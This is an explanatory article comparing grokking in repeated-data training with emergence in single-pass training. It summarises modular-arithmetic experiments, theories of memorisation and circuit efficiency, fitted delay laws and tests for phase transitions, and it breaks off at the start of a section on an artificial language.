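# Grokking and emergence in single-pass training: how they differ and what experiments tell them apart

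## Background: two ways of using data, and the two phenomena

Grokking and emergence are two kinds of abrupt improvement in neural network training. Grokking happens when a network trains repeatedly on a small, fixed collection of examples. The network soon gets all of them right but fails on examples outside the collection. It gets those right only much later, in one famous case after a thousand times as much training. Emergence under data scaling happens when a network trains on a continuing supply of new examples, sees each about once, and suddenly gains an ability after a long period of little progress. On a graph of accuracy against training time, both can look like a flat line followed by a jump, although the two kinds of training use data differently.

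### Teaching a network to add

One example task is adding two whole numbers from 0 to 96 modulo 97, which means subtracting 97 whenever the total reaches 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. The network receives the two numbers as bare symbols, with nothing to show that 61 comes after 60, and outputs a probability for each of the 97 possible answers.

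The loss measures how wrong those outputs are. The usual choice for this task is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 97 answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.6, while one that is nearly certain of the right answer has a loss close to zero. Accuracy is a cruder measure. It is the share of sums for which the network gives the correct answer the highest probability, so the loss can keep falling long after accuracy has reached 100%.

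Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A step normally uses only a batch of examples, such as 512 sums. An epoch is one full pass through all the training examples.

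To find out whether a network has learned to add or has only learned some answers, the experimenter holds back part of the table. The training set, which is used to update the network, might contain 4,705 of the sums, about half. The other 4,704 form the test set, which is never used for updates. (Many papers on grokking call this the validation set.) Memorisation is low loss on particular training examples that does not extend to new examples from the same source. Here, a network that had only memorised would act as a lookup table with 4,705 entries and would be no use on any other sum. The generalisation gap is the loss on unseen examples minus the loss on examples already used for training. It is large for the lookup table and close to zero for a network that computes the sum.

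Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours solutions with small weights. A weight stays large only if the gradient keeps building it up. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, both common settings in this literature, the usual implementation multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step.

### Repeating examples, or using each one once

D is the number of distinct examples (the data budget), B is the batch size and T is the number of steps. The training budget is B × T examples, including repeats.

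In repeated-data training, the dataset size D and the number of training steps T can be changed independently. With batch size B, training uses each example BT/D times on average. For example, with 4,705 sums and batches of 512, an epoch takes about nine steps, and a run of 100,000 steps uses each sum nearly 11,000 times. An experimenter can measure the effect of each variable separately by training ten times longer on the same sums, or by removing half the sums and training for the same number of steps.

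In single-pass training, also called online learning, every batch is fresh, so the number of distinct examples D equals the batch size B times the number of steps T. The only way to change D or T without changing the other is to change B, which also changes how noisy each step is. Addition modulo 97 is too small a task for this regime, since batches of 512 would exhaust the whole table in about 18 steps. A prime near 100,000 would be large enough, since it allows about ten billion sums and a million steps would use about 5% of them. Each sum would then be new to the network when it arrives, so the loss on a batch, measured before the update, would serve as both the training loss and the loss on unseen examples.

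The distinction matters in practice because developers of language models are running short of good text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on models that act as agents, cites grokking as a reason to think that more training steps on the same data might produce generalisation when D can no longer grow. This is a suggestion rather than a result about language models, and the original observations of grokking come from tasks about as small as the one above.

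### How grokking was found

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, wanted to know how many example sums a language model needed before it could add any two numbers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), their models memorised the examples and failed on other sums until the pair accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours and returned to find models that could add. Alethea Power, who led the team, says in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) that the person training the network went on vacation and forgot to switch it off.

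Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) published the finding in *Grokking* and named it after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction verb for understanding something so fully that one merges with it. Their datasets were tables of equations a ∘ b = c, where ∘ might be addition or division modulo 97, or the composition of two permutations. They trained a network on a random part of each table, and it had to fill in the rest. The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

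Their best-known run used division modulo 97 with half of the table for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000, which at the team's usual batch size is roughly 110,000 passes through the same equations. The delay was this long partly because Power and colleagues used no weight decay and allowed a million steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. The thousandfold delay is therefore an extreme case; most of their other experiments used a weight decay of 1 and were limited to 100,000 steps or fewer. The run does show that grokking can occur without explicit weight decay, although weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the other interventions they tried.

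For the composition of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, each cut of 1% in the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times longer. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets the two accuracy curves rose almost together, so the long delay occurs when the training set is close to the smallest that allows generalisation. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95% of the table in training, the networks had only memorised the training data when the training budget ran out.

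Power and colleagues noted that earlier work on algorithmic tasks had mostly given networks unlimited data, whereas they were studying what happens when data are scarce.

### A definition by two times

We can define grokking using an accuracy threshold α and a minimum delay Δ. Let t_train be the first step at which training accuracy exceeds α, and t_test the first step at which test accuracy does. A run groks if both steps fall within the training budget and t_test − t_train is at least Δ.

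Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, set α at 90%, the budget at 100,000 steps and Δ at 1,000 steps. The same three numbers sort every run into one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Training accuracy passes 90% | Test accuracy passes 90% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | none to measure |
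| Confusion | no | no | none to measure |

Comprehension is ordinary learning, in which the network generalises as soon as it fits the training data, or almost as soon. Liu and colleagues trained many small networks with different learning rates and weight decays and mapped the results, with grokking forming a band between comprehension and memorisation. They suspected that grokking resulted from badly chosen settings. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, weight decay on the later layers made generalisation happen much earlier. Strong dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, brought generalisation under 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

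Changing a single setting, such as weight decay, can produce every outcome in the table. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to tell whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the network only memorised. With more it grokked, with more again it generalised straight away, and with too much it learned nothing.

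The thresholds are conventions, and they can put a familiar run in an unexpected category, as two runs described in the literature as grokking show. In the division experiment of Power and colleagues, the most famous example, test accuracy had barely moved by step 100,000, so the run counts as memorisation under the criteria of Liu and colleagues. *ExPLAIND* (2025) describes a transformer learning addition modulo 113 that reached nearly perfect training accuracy around step 800 and 100% test accuracy at step 1,939, a little over twice as long. That delay of about 1,100 steps is just above the threshold for grokking, and with both times taken at 90% accuracy the run might fall above or below it.

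We can therefore say that a network has only memorised its data only for a given training budget. Until it generalises, a network that eventually will looks the same as one that never will. Hattie Zhou, a researcher who was not involved in the discovery, told MIT Technology Review of her worry that perhaps nobody can be confident that a model has stopped learning.

In at least one setting, a very small change to how the data are split makes the failure look lasting. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) split the table for addition modulo 97 so that a + b and b + a always landed in the same half. A random split separates about half of these mirrored pairs, so many test sums have their mirror image in the training set. With every pair kept together, the networks fitted their training sums, but test accuracy stayed low across ten random seeds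 and different splits. The architecture, optimiser and number of training examples were the same as in the ordinary grokking experiment. As the share of pairs kept together dropped towards 70%, grokking gradually came back. This complicates the idea of a critical dataset size, the number of distinct examples above which repeated-data training ends in generalisation, because generalisation also depends on how much those examples reveal about the rest of the table.

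Some papers, such as *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), use the names of the outcomes for stages within one run, so that a network that groks first passes through memorisation. The definition of grokking specifies only the timing, not what the network is doing between t_train and t_test, so two runs with the same delay may have little else in common. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) discusses the possibility that "grokking" covers several distinct mechanisms.

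### Double descent

Grokking may remind some readers of double descent. Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, because a large model can fit accidental patterns in its training set (overfitting). In double descent, the error then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes this second fall as typically beginning where training loss is close to zero. Double descent is usually plotted against the number of parameters, so each point on the curve is a separate network, whereas grokking is a late improvement within a single run. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) also draws this contrast.

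Double descent can occur over training time as well as model size. *Deep double descent*, from OpenAI, presents this epoch-wise version as a regime in which training for longer reverses overfitting. It differs less from grokking than the model-size version does. Epoch-wise double descent refers to the shape of the test-error curve, whatever its level, while grokking refers to the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. In the standard cases of grokking, test accuracy stays near chance for most of that delay. One run can fit both descriptions. In the division experiment, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell.

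Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) propose in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that the same dynamics produce grokking and double descent. They hypothesise that a network learns different patterns at different speeds, and is slow to learn some that generalise well. On this account, double descent occurs if the patterns learned quickly already work fairly well on test data. If those patterns are nearly useless on test data, test accuracy stays at its floor until the network learns the slower ones, which is grokking. Their support includes a simplified model of pattern learning, so the hypothesis remains a conjecture about real networks. Even if it is right, the two-time definition still identifies the runs that matter for the comparison with emergence.

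### Emergence, and three things to plot it against

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above that level. Other definitions exist, but the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this one as the most used in academic work.

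"Scale" can mean at least three things: model size (the number of parameters), compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), or data (the number of training examples).

Wei and colleagues plotted the first two but not data, because many developers had trained all the models in a family on the same number of examples. One of their examples was the GPT-3 family of 2020, whose models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction, until the version with 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Each point on that graph is a different network. The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same number of examples, so the jump in arithmetic doesn't show what more data would have done. Later researchers disputed whether jumps of this kind are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring, and more recent work has found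 sudden gains on continuous measures too.

Plots of emergence under data scaling have data on the horizontal axis. In the form that matters here, this is the amount of data used so far in one run. The experimenter trains a single network of fixed size in a single pass and tests it along the way, so every point on the plot comes from the same network. Compute rises in step with data, so the axis could also be labeled compute. Stopping the run early gives nearly the same network as starting with a smaller data budget, apart from details such as the learning rate schedule. In single-pass training, more training therefore means more data. Repeated-data training can continue without new data, and grokking is an improvement that appears during this further training.

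In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sentences from an artificial language, rarely repeating a sentence, and saw several abilities appear suddenly. The curves resembled those of grokking, which already had detailed explanations. But several of those explanations start from a network that has memorised its training set perfectly, and Lubana and colleagues doubted that they would help much when a network rarely sees an example twice. This raises the question of whether an explanation of grokking can also explain emergence in single-pass training.

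## Explanations of grokking that begin with memorisation

The explanations that Lubana and colleagues doubted must account for what keeps changing a network's weights once its training loss is close to zero, and why the change takes so long to improve performance on unseen examples. Explanations based on a shift from lazy training to feature learning form a separate family. The explanations below come mostly from studies of modular addition, where researchers can work out exactly what a trained network computes.

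### Inside a network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. Every step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network quickly got all the training pairs right but did not generalise until around epoch 10,000.

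The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a given frequency k, which is a whole number, it turns a into the angle x = 2πka/113 and b into the angle y = 2πkb/113, and stores the sine and cosine of each. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. Subtracting 113 from a total removes only complete turns, so the wrap-around takes care of itself. The middle of the network combines the stored values using a standard identity from trigonometry and its counterpart for the sine:

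cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Each candidate answer c has its own angle, z = 2πkc/113, and for each one the output layer computes

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113. The network adds these values over several frequencies to get a score, or logit, for each answer, then converts the logits into probabilities.

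One frequency alone would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They checked this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Without the key frequencies, performance was no better than guessing. When they deleted all the other frequencies, the test loss fell by 70%. Networks with different random starting weights used different frequencies but the same algorithm.

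### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures, which change gradually before the network's behaviour changes abruptly. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit for adding angles improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to use the circuit instead.

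These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. Before cleanup, the circuit contributes the right answer to the network's output on an unseen pair, but the weights that store the training pairs add enough noise to hide it. Once the circuit can handle the training pairs by itself, the memorising weights no longer lower the loss by much, and weight decay removes them. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which fits this description.

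The two measures explain the run only in hindsight, because choosing the key frequencies requires the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. In all five runs that differed only in their random seeds, memorisation finished by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases ended at different times.

This account requires a fixed training set that the network can memorise before the circuit is ready, and something that keeps changing the weights after the training loss is close to zero. In these experiments, weight decay did this. Without it, the network did not grok and the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Power and colleagues did see grokking without weight decay, but in a run of a million steps, 25 times as long as the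 runs in these experiments.

Nanda and colleagues write that stronger weight decay makes grokking faster. The epoch counts printed beside that claim contradict it, but the later measurements described below support it.

### A narrow window of data

Grokking also depended on the size of the training set. With everything else unchanged, networks trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs grokked, taking longer when they had less data within that range. Those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately, with training and test loss falling together. Those trained on 10 or 20% did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. On three other tasks, the gap between training and test loss also disappeared when every training step used fresh examples.

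The range of training set sizes that produces grokking changes with the size of the task. Modulo 53, a 30% training set holds about 840 pairs, and the networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1, though they grokked when Nanda and colleagues raised it to 5. Modulo 401, 30% is about 48,000 pairs, and the networks generalised immediately at every weight decay tried. They did the same with 20%, but only memorised with 5% or 10%. Neither the number of examples nor the percentage determines the outcome by itself. The 10% training set modulo 401 holds about 16,000 pairs, four times as many as the set that produced grokking modulo 113, and 20% was enough modulo 401 but too little modulo 113.

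### Circuit efficiency

More data should favour the general rule because a lookup table needs another entry for every new example, while a rule for addition stays the same. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a theory with testable predictions.

These explanations treat the network as a mixture of a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, both of which can get every training example right. Larger logits raise the probability of the right answers, which lowers the cross-entropy loss even after accuracy has reached 100%, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights in both circuits. Weight decay shrinks them. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). When gradient descent and weight decay balance, the more efficient circuit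 is stronger.

Grokking then follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first. As the generalising circuit develops, training can further reduce the total of loss and weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one, so test accuracy rises. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all examples and one correct only on the training set. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each table. They got a grokking curve when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

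Dataset size matters because only the memorising circuit needs more squared weight as the dataset grows. To use invented numbers, suppose that producing logits of a certain size takes the memorising circuit 0.5 units of squared weight per training example, and takes the generalising circuit 600 units however many examples there are.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of generalising | Cheaper circuit |
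|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 600 | memorising |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | equal |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 | generalising |

The critical dataset size is 1,200 examples. A network with 3,000 examples memorises them first, with a penalty of 1,500, and can later reduce that penalty by 900 by switching to the rule. With 400 examples, switching would increase the penalty by 400, so the network continues to memorise however long it trains. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the two penalties are still equal at 1,200 examples. The theory therefore predicts that the strength of weight decay affects how soon a network groks, but not the critical dataset size.

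Varma and colleagues tested how dataset size affects the weights that memorising and generalising networks need to produce the same logits, again using addition modulo 113. They trained the memorising networks on random answers, which follow no rule and so can only be memorised. For the generalising networks, they trained on large parts of the table and kept only the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, and the generalising networks did not. The size of the weights needed varied a good deal between random seeds.

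#### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorisation becomes more efficient again and the network should lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the entire table until the networks could add any pair, then continued with subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The change from high to low test accuracy was sharp, and it came at almost the same subset size whatever the weight decay. The networks had already trained on every pair in the subsets, so this differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new material. Similar tests on nine other tasks mostly gave the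 same result.

Close to the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them and middling test accuracy, which is called semi-grokking. The evidence for it is weaker, partly because the theory did not strictly predict it, since training might equally have settled on one circuit or the other. Out of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended in semi-grokking.

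One of the 200 runs used 1,532 pairs, or 12% of the table. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100%. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation at 10% or 20% with nearly the same network, but they stopped after 40,000 epochs. The lower edge of their data window therefore depends at least partly on how long they trained. The critical size, if there is one, is well below 30% of the table.

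#### Problems for the efficiency account

Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach around 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The relative efficiency of the two circuits cannot be the whole explanation, because a network's starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

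The experiment modulo 53 also seems to conflict with the theory, which predicts that the strength of weight decay does not affect the critical size. Raising the decay from 1 to 5 turned memorisation into grokking on the same number of examples. This result could still fit the theory if the networks with a decay of 1 would have generalised eventually. Nanda and colleagues suggested instead that a lookup table for so few pairs is small, so only strong decay favours the rule over it.

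A more direct challenge comes from distillation, in which one network learns to match another's output probabilities. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a teacher on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it to train a student on arithmetic modulo 107. With 20% of the pairs, networks without a teacher failed to generalise within 30,000 steps, while those with one generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while their weights were growing. Singh and colleagues conclude that cleanup by weight decay does not explain grokking. The result shows that a network can generalise without its weights shrinking. But a teacher's probabilities carry more information than a list of correct answers, and this teacher had already found the rule, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how a network finds the rule alone.

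The theory also assumes that the generalising circuit develops more slowly but doesn't explain why, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on weight decay too, so explaining runs without it, like the original one of Power and colleagues, requires some other pressure towards efficient circuits, perhaps one built into gradient descent.

In its current form, the circuit-efficiency explanation requires weight decay and a fixed training set larger than the critical size. The set must be fixed because the weight norm needed to memorise has a definite value only for a definite list of examples. The network must also see the examples often enough to memorise them before the slower, generalising circuit takes over.

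### Slow representations, fast fitting

Liu and colleagues, whose four outcomes appear in the previous section, instead attribute the delay to how the network represents numbers internally. Their theory uses a simplified network that learns ordinary addition of two digits from 0 to 9. The network assigns each digit i a vector E_i, adds the vectors of the two digits, and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. If i + j and j + i count as the same sum, there are 55 sums to learn.

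Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the vectors satisfy E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same input for both sums. It has learned to output 14 for 6 + 8, so it also outputs 14 for 5 + 9. Geometrically, the four vectors form a parallelogram. If the vectors for all ten digits are evenly spaced along a line, every such equality holds and the network can add any pair.

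Training can produce this arrangement because of sums in the training set that share an answer. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both there, a decoder that fits them perfectly, and that gives different outputs for different inputs, forces the two vector totals to be equal. Liu and colleagues replace the real training process with a simpler one that pulls such totals together. It minimises

ℓ = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² ÷ Σ|E_k|²

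where the average runs over pairs of training sums with i + j = m + n. Dividing by the total size of the vectors stops the loss from falling merely because they all shrink.

Under this simplified loss, each departure from the even spacing decays exponentially. The slowest decays at a rate λ₃, which depends on the training set, so the time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ₃. With too few training sums, λ₃ is zero because some digits can move without breaking any of the required equalities, and the loss doesn't push them towards even spacing. The predicted threshold is about 40% of the sums. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to form the line also rose steeply as the training set shrank towards 40%.

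A rough count gives the same figure. Ten evenly spaced points on a line can have any starting point and any spacing, so the training set must provide eight independent equations. A group of n training sums with the same answer gives n − 1 equations. A random 40% of the table is 22 sums. These have between 13 and 14 different answers on average, so they give eight or nine equations.

The 40% figure appears to be specific to this tiny task, because the number of equations needed grows in proportion to the number of symbols, while the number of possible sums grows with the square of the number of symbols. With 100 symbols, about 300 of the 5,050 possible sums, or about 6%, would supply enough equations.

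For Liu and colleagues, the critical dataset size is therefore the size of the smallest training set that determines the right representation, whereas for Varma and colleagues it is the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the choice of examples matters as well as their number, and two training sets of equal size can have different values of λ₃. Tian and colleagues similarly prevented grokking by changing the split but not the number of examples, though the simplified network cannot reproduce that experiment because it treats a + b and b + a as identical. Varma and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' theory does not explain semi-grokking.

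The delay occurs because the decoder can learn the right answer for every training sum while the vectors are still in disorder. If it learns quickly, training accuracy reaches 100% long before the vectors line up. Liu and colleagues varied the speeds of the decoder and the vectors separately. With a fast decoder and slow vectors, the model only memorised. When the vectors moved somewhat faster than the decoder, the model generalised without delay. Weight decay, which was applied only to the decoder, affected this balance.

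This account requires a fixed training set with enough related examples to determine the representation, and a decoder that can fit those examples before the representation is learned. Weight decay is optional, but at least in the derivation, the training loss must be zero, because otherwise the vector totals need not be equal.

### Measuring how long grokking takes

All three accounts imply that the delay depends on measurable quantities, and in 2026 several groups fitted formulas to it. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks without attention on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using 384 combinations of settings. The fitted number of steps to 95% test accuracy was

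T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width of the network, D here is the fraction of the table in training, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width made it only about 1.2 times as fast. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in log T.

The power law summarises a wide range of conditions but misses what happens near the edge of the data window. The smallest training fraction in the fit was 30%. Under the formula, going from 30% to 29% would lengthen training by about 7%, whereas Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40 to 50% for each cut of one percentage point on their permutation task. A power law also gives a finite training time for any amount of data, so it has no critical dataset size. The 297 runs behind the fit include some with a delay of only 100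 steps, which Liu and colleagues would class as comprehension.

Kataria also proposes a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1, below which memorisation is stable. The evidence that it is permanent is weak. At a decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% of the runs generalised within 150,000 steps, but some did. By the fitted formula, training takes over four times as long at 0.1 as at 1, so some of the runs that failed may have needed more time.

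Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the delay from the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. If the memorising solution has larger weights than the general one, the delay is the time needed to shrink from one to the other:

T_grok − T_mem ∝ (1/ηλ) × log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which the network memorises and generalises, and the two squared norms measure its weights after each event. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the factor 1/ηλ is 1,000 steps. The ratio of squared norms in the experiments ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, which gives a delay of 2,000 to 3,400 steps, up to a constant factor. Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate. Stronger decay therefore shortens the delay, but if it is too strong, the network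 cannot reach the general solution.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives the same inverse relationship and finds an exponential decline during the delay in most of the runs it could fit well. The decline was only about a quarter as fast as expected for plain gradient descent. Agreement with the formula does not confirm any particular explanation based on circuits, because, as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out, models whose internal features never change show the same dependence on 1/ηλ.

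Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether the size of the weights (their norm) controls when grokking happens or only falls at the same time. Without intervention, their networks generalised when the norm had fallen to nearly the same value each time. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks grokked at every multiple in the main test, but the time needed rose exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each additional 10% of that value. A single rescaling made little difference, because training soon restored the norm.

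A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking, which fits the growing weights that Singh and colleagues saw in their students. But the norm does determine how quickly grokking happens in these networks. Its effect changed in a transformer with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals, because the overall size of the weights then has less influence on the output.

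### A race that depends on model size

Liu et al. and Varma et al. both assume that memorising is faster than generalising. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the two speeds separately. They trained small transformers of many sizes on half the table for division modulo a prime and recorded how long each took to generalise. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks of the same sizes on an equal quantity of random answers, which can only be memorised.

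A transformer can have enough capacity to store its training set and still generalise without grokking. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so the training set modulo 113 would fit into about 55,000 parameters. Some larger networks generalised without any delay, because they memorised slowly and learned the rule first. As the networks grew, both memorisation and generalisation became faster, but memorisation sped up more. Consistent grokking, with a delay in all ten random seeds, began near the size at which memorisation became faster than generalisation.

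Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes ranked almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The observed sizes were consistently smaller than predicted, typically by about 32%. One possible reason is that the network may also be memorising during the measured time to generalise.

Song and Ye then fitted formulas to both times and extended them to larger tables. A larger table takes longer to memorise, and the formulas predicted that beyond a prime of about 168 no network of any size would grok consistently. When they ran the experiment, they found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. This explains the upper edge of the data window, including the networks modulo 401 that generalised immediately. With enough distinct examples, memorisation no longer comes before generalisation, so there is no delay.

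### Is grokking a phase transition?

Papers on grokking often borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, where it has a stricter meaning than a steep curve. A true phase transition, such as water freezing, is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system and is rounded in any finite one. A steep curve at one size is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. Physicists compare systems of several sizes and check whether the change sharpens around a common point, and whether the fluctuations there keep growing as the systems get larger.

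Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition, using the prime p as the system size and the training fraction in place of temperature. For each trained network, they measured how concentrated the variation in its internal representations was in the five strongest directions, because it is more concentrated in networks that have learned the rule. They trained networks for 13 primes and 10 training fractions, with 50 random seeds for each combination.

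The change sharpened as p grew. A statistic that should have the same value for every p at a true transition did so at a training fraction of about 0.39, and a second set of runs with primes up to 397 moved the estimate to 0.42. Fluctuations between seeds also grew with p. A formula in which they grow without limit fitted better than one in which they level off, and its advantage increased with the larger primes. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is continuous or first-order, meaning that the measured quantity jumps at the boundary, as density does when water boils.

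This transition occurs as the amount of data changes, with each network measured late in training. The test therefore does not show that the abrupt rise in test accuracy within one run is a phase transition. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses bursts in the gradients during training and reports that their effective dimension changes gradually as a network passes through grokking. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) looks for a transition as weight decay changes, but describes its test as underpowered because the comparison across model sizes used only three levels of decay.

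The boundary is also less universal than a melting point. Nanda and colleagues saw immediate generalisation modulo 401 with 20% of the pairs, while Bi and colleagues place the transition at about twice that fraction for primes of nearly the same size. The two groups used different architectures and learning rates. If the boundary does mark where generalisation begins, its location depends on the network and its training as well as on the task.

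## Emergence under data scaling in single-pass training

Lubana and colleagues designed the artificial language in their single-pass experiment, so they knew in advance every rule the network could learn. They also proposed a stricter definition of emergence than the usual one.

### A stricter definition

The definition of emergence by Wei and colleagues, which compares smaller and larger models, describes the shape of a graph and leaves the cause open. For Lubana and colleagues, an ability is emergent as data, compute or model size increases if it meets three conditions:

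1. Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the ability.
2. Several tasks show this kind of improvement at the same time.
3. The network learns some structure in the process that generates the data, and the improvement goes along with learning it.

The jump in arithmetic performance among the GPT-3 models meets the first condition. To show that it meets the other two, a researcher would have to find other tasks that improved at the same model size and work out what the larger models had learned that helped with all of them. The third condition comes from physics, where an order parameter measures the order that forms in a system, such as the regular arrangement of atoms in a freezing liquid.

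This wording comes from the 2024 preprint. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, Lubana and colleagues replaced "nonlinear" with "discontinuous". Almost any learning curve is nonlinear, and no curve from a single run is strictly discontinuous, because each training step changes the network only a little. Neither version sets a numerical threshold like the 1,000-step delay that Liu and colleagues used for grokking, so readers still have to look at the curve to judge whether an improvement is sudden.

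Chance can affect where a jump appears on graphs that compare separate networks, like those of Wei and colleagues. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a blog post about the Pythia family of open language models, compares models trained from ten random starting points and concludes that chance strongly affects whether an ability appears at a given size. Lubana and colleagues instead followed each network through training, with three random seeds for most results.

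### An artificial language

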